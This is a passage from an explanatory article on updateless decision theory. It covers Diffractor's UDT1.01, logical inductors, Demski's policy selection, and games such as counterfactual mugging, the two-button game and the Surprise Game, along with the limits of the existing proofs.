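In the example of Omega's program, however, the rule seems to give the wrong answer. Just before the toss, the agent estimated the influence at 0.005, so under the rule it refuses to pay even after finding that the influence is 0.6. It loses the $24.58 available from a plan that responds to the analysis.

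### Asking an earlier self a new question

The rule also requires the agent's earlier self to have beliefs about situations it may never have considered. Diffractor proposes treating those beliefs as a procedure that the agent can run later on any question. The procedure may take time proportional to the length of the question, which is enough to parse the question but not to do much more.

Suppose Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on whether the trillionth digit of π is even. The earlier self can't compute this digit in the time allowed, so the agent pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the earlier self sees the answer at once and the agent refuses. Oddly, the agent also refuses if Omega specifies the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" for several months, because the question is then long enough for the earlier self to compute the digit.

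These beliefs might come from a *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market where simple programs bet on them. In the standard version, programs can base a bet on the price of any statement, so the agent can't find one price without working out the rest. Diffractor's version uses a market arranged like a hotel with infinitely many floors, where longer statements are on higher floors. A program betting on one floor can use prices only from that floor or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so the agent can calculate it when needed.

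This restriction prevents programs from correcting the price of a short statement by looking at the prices of much longer ones. Diffractor had used such corrections to argue that UDT1.01 is the best rule. Programs can also move a price by betting very little money, so the market might assign a large influence to too many decisions, and the agent would then keep following its early plans. An auction might prevent this by making programs put down more money for large claims, but the details are unsolved. Beliefs about sufficiently long statements will be poor in any case.

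### Letting an early state choose the policy

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) offers a simpler approach. Let Pₙ be a logical inductor's beliefs after n stages. The agent first runs the inductor to an earlier stage f(n), such as log n, and uses those beliefs to choose a program. It then gives the program the later beliefs Pₙ, and the program outputs an action. If f(n) = log₂ n, an agent that can run the inductor for a million stages chooses its program after about twenty.

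In its early state, the agent thus decides how to use what it will later know. In the example of Omega's program, it could choose "pay on heads if Pₙ puts the influence above 0.01", and it would collect the $24.58. It doesn't need a separate entry for each possible estimate, but it has to judge which program is best, and its early beliefs may be too poor to do that well.

Demski applies this to a counterfactual mugging in which a hard calculation replaces the coin. If the early state can't do the calculation, it gives both results some probability and learns to choose a program that pays. If it can, the calculation already shows that the agent won't benefit, so the agent refuses.

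The method also helps in Newcomb's problem when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent could simulate the predictor, learn what is in the closed box, and take both boxes. But if the agent's early state chooses its program early enough for the predictor to work out the choice, it can choose to take only the closed box, and the predictor fills that box.

It is hard to decide how early a stage of the inductor to use. Its probabilities may be almost arbitrary at a very early stage, but later they may already reflect the facts that the agent should have ignored. A slower-growing f lets the agent handle predictors and muggings based on easier calculations, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principled way to choose f.

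In the comments, Richard Ngo asks whether the agent could use an even earlier state, P_f(f(n)), to decide how to use P_f(n). An agent with a million stages would then make this decision using its beliefs after about four stages. Soto answers that extra levels can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off, because choices based on the earliest state may still be silly. Demski would rather rely on human intuitions about what an AI should be updateless about.

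Demski's later essay *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* explains that the early state is a weak point because logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short time. At the very least, the agent would need to recognise at that stage how poor its beliefs are, so that it could postpone its choice. Demski suggests that an agent might learn to be updateless instead of starting out that way, and Diffractor's argument leads to the same idea.

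Demski's agent uses one early state to choose a program for everything, whereas UDT1.01 uses current beliefs for effects on the future and goes back to an earlier self only for other effects. Going back works well with a coin, because there is a clear last moment before the toss. A digit of π has no such moment, so Diffractor has to decide how long the earlier self may think. The limit Diffractor chooses is proportional to the question's length, and that choice needs separate justification.

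Demski also describes a problem that he thinks no choice of f can solve. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if the agent crosses only as a random experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches an argument that, as f(n) grows, the early state eventually proves that crossing always leads to 0, and the agent stops crossing except in experiments. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano questions it in the comments.

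### Where effects don't add up

Local affineness fails when the effect of one decision depends on another. Demski and colleagues give an example much like the earlier coin game that rewarded matching answers. An agent presses a red or green button on each of two tries, knowing which try it is on but not what it pressed on the other. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each.

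UDT1.01 has the same weakness here as UDT 1.0. The agent presses green only if it thinks the probability of green on the other try is above one third, so an agent that starts out expecting to press red presses red and gets $5 instead of $10.

Diffractor accepts that the rule may stop at a policy that no small change improves, but hopes this will rarely be serious when a policy has very many entries, as with the many adjustable numbers in a neural network. Extra entries don't help, however, if they belong to separate problems. For example, an agent that plays a hundred unrelated button games can get stuck in every one of them.

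Even if all the probabilities are locally affine, the ex ante value may not be. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. The fight is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that it is prepared equals the agent's own probability of fighting, p. The ex ante value is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/16. Every probability here changes in a straight line with p, but the chance of winning is a product of two of them.

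UDT1.01 can still do well in this game. A small increase in p raises the value if p is below 1/4 and lowers it if p is above, so the agent fights whenever it estimates that its probability of fighting is below 1/4. Diffractor expects a good logical inductor to learn this pattern and keep its estimate close to 1/4. The agent would then fight about a quarter of the time without using random numbers. The value has only one peak in this game, unlike in the button game.

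An agent can also approximate a problem that isn't locally affine by calculating the effects of small changes to its expected policy. This works only near that policy. In the environment that rewards exactly one policy, the approximation correctly gives a drop in the probability of the reward from 1 to 0 when one entry changes, but it gives a probability of −1 when two entries change.

### What has been proved

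Diffractor claims that, at any plannable history, making the agent slightly more likely to use UDT1.01 is at least as good as making it slightly more likely to use any other way of responding there to planned and unplanned information. This optimality claim covers only small changes, so it doesn't rule out getting stuck at red in the button game. It also needs assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong. They would apparently have to exclude the example of Omega's program, where paying only after a favourable analysis does better.

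The only other relevant theorems are Demski and colleagues' results about self-modification, which they present as mathematical sketches. The simplest one for UDT 1.0 assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent when considered separately. The agent that keeps pressing red violates this assumption, because pressing green looks worse to it on each try. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, and their theorem doesn't cover how an agent would estimate the influence of its actions.

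Diffractor planned ten posts and promised that the eighth would contain an algorithm. The sequence's page lists only the first five, all from 2024, and the description of *UDT1.01* still presents the algorithm as forthcoming.
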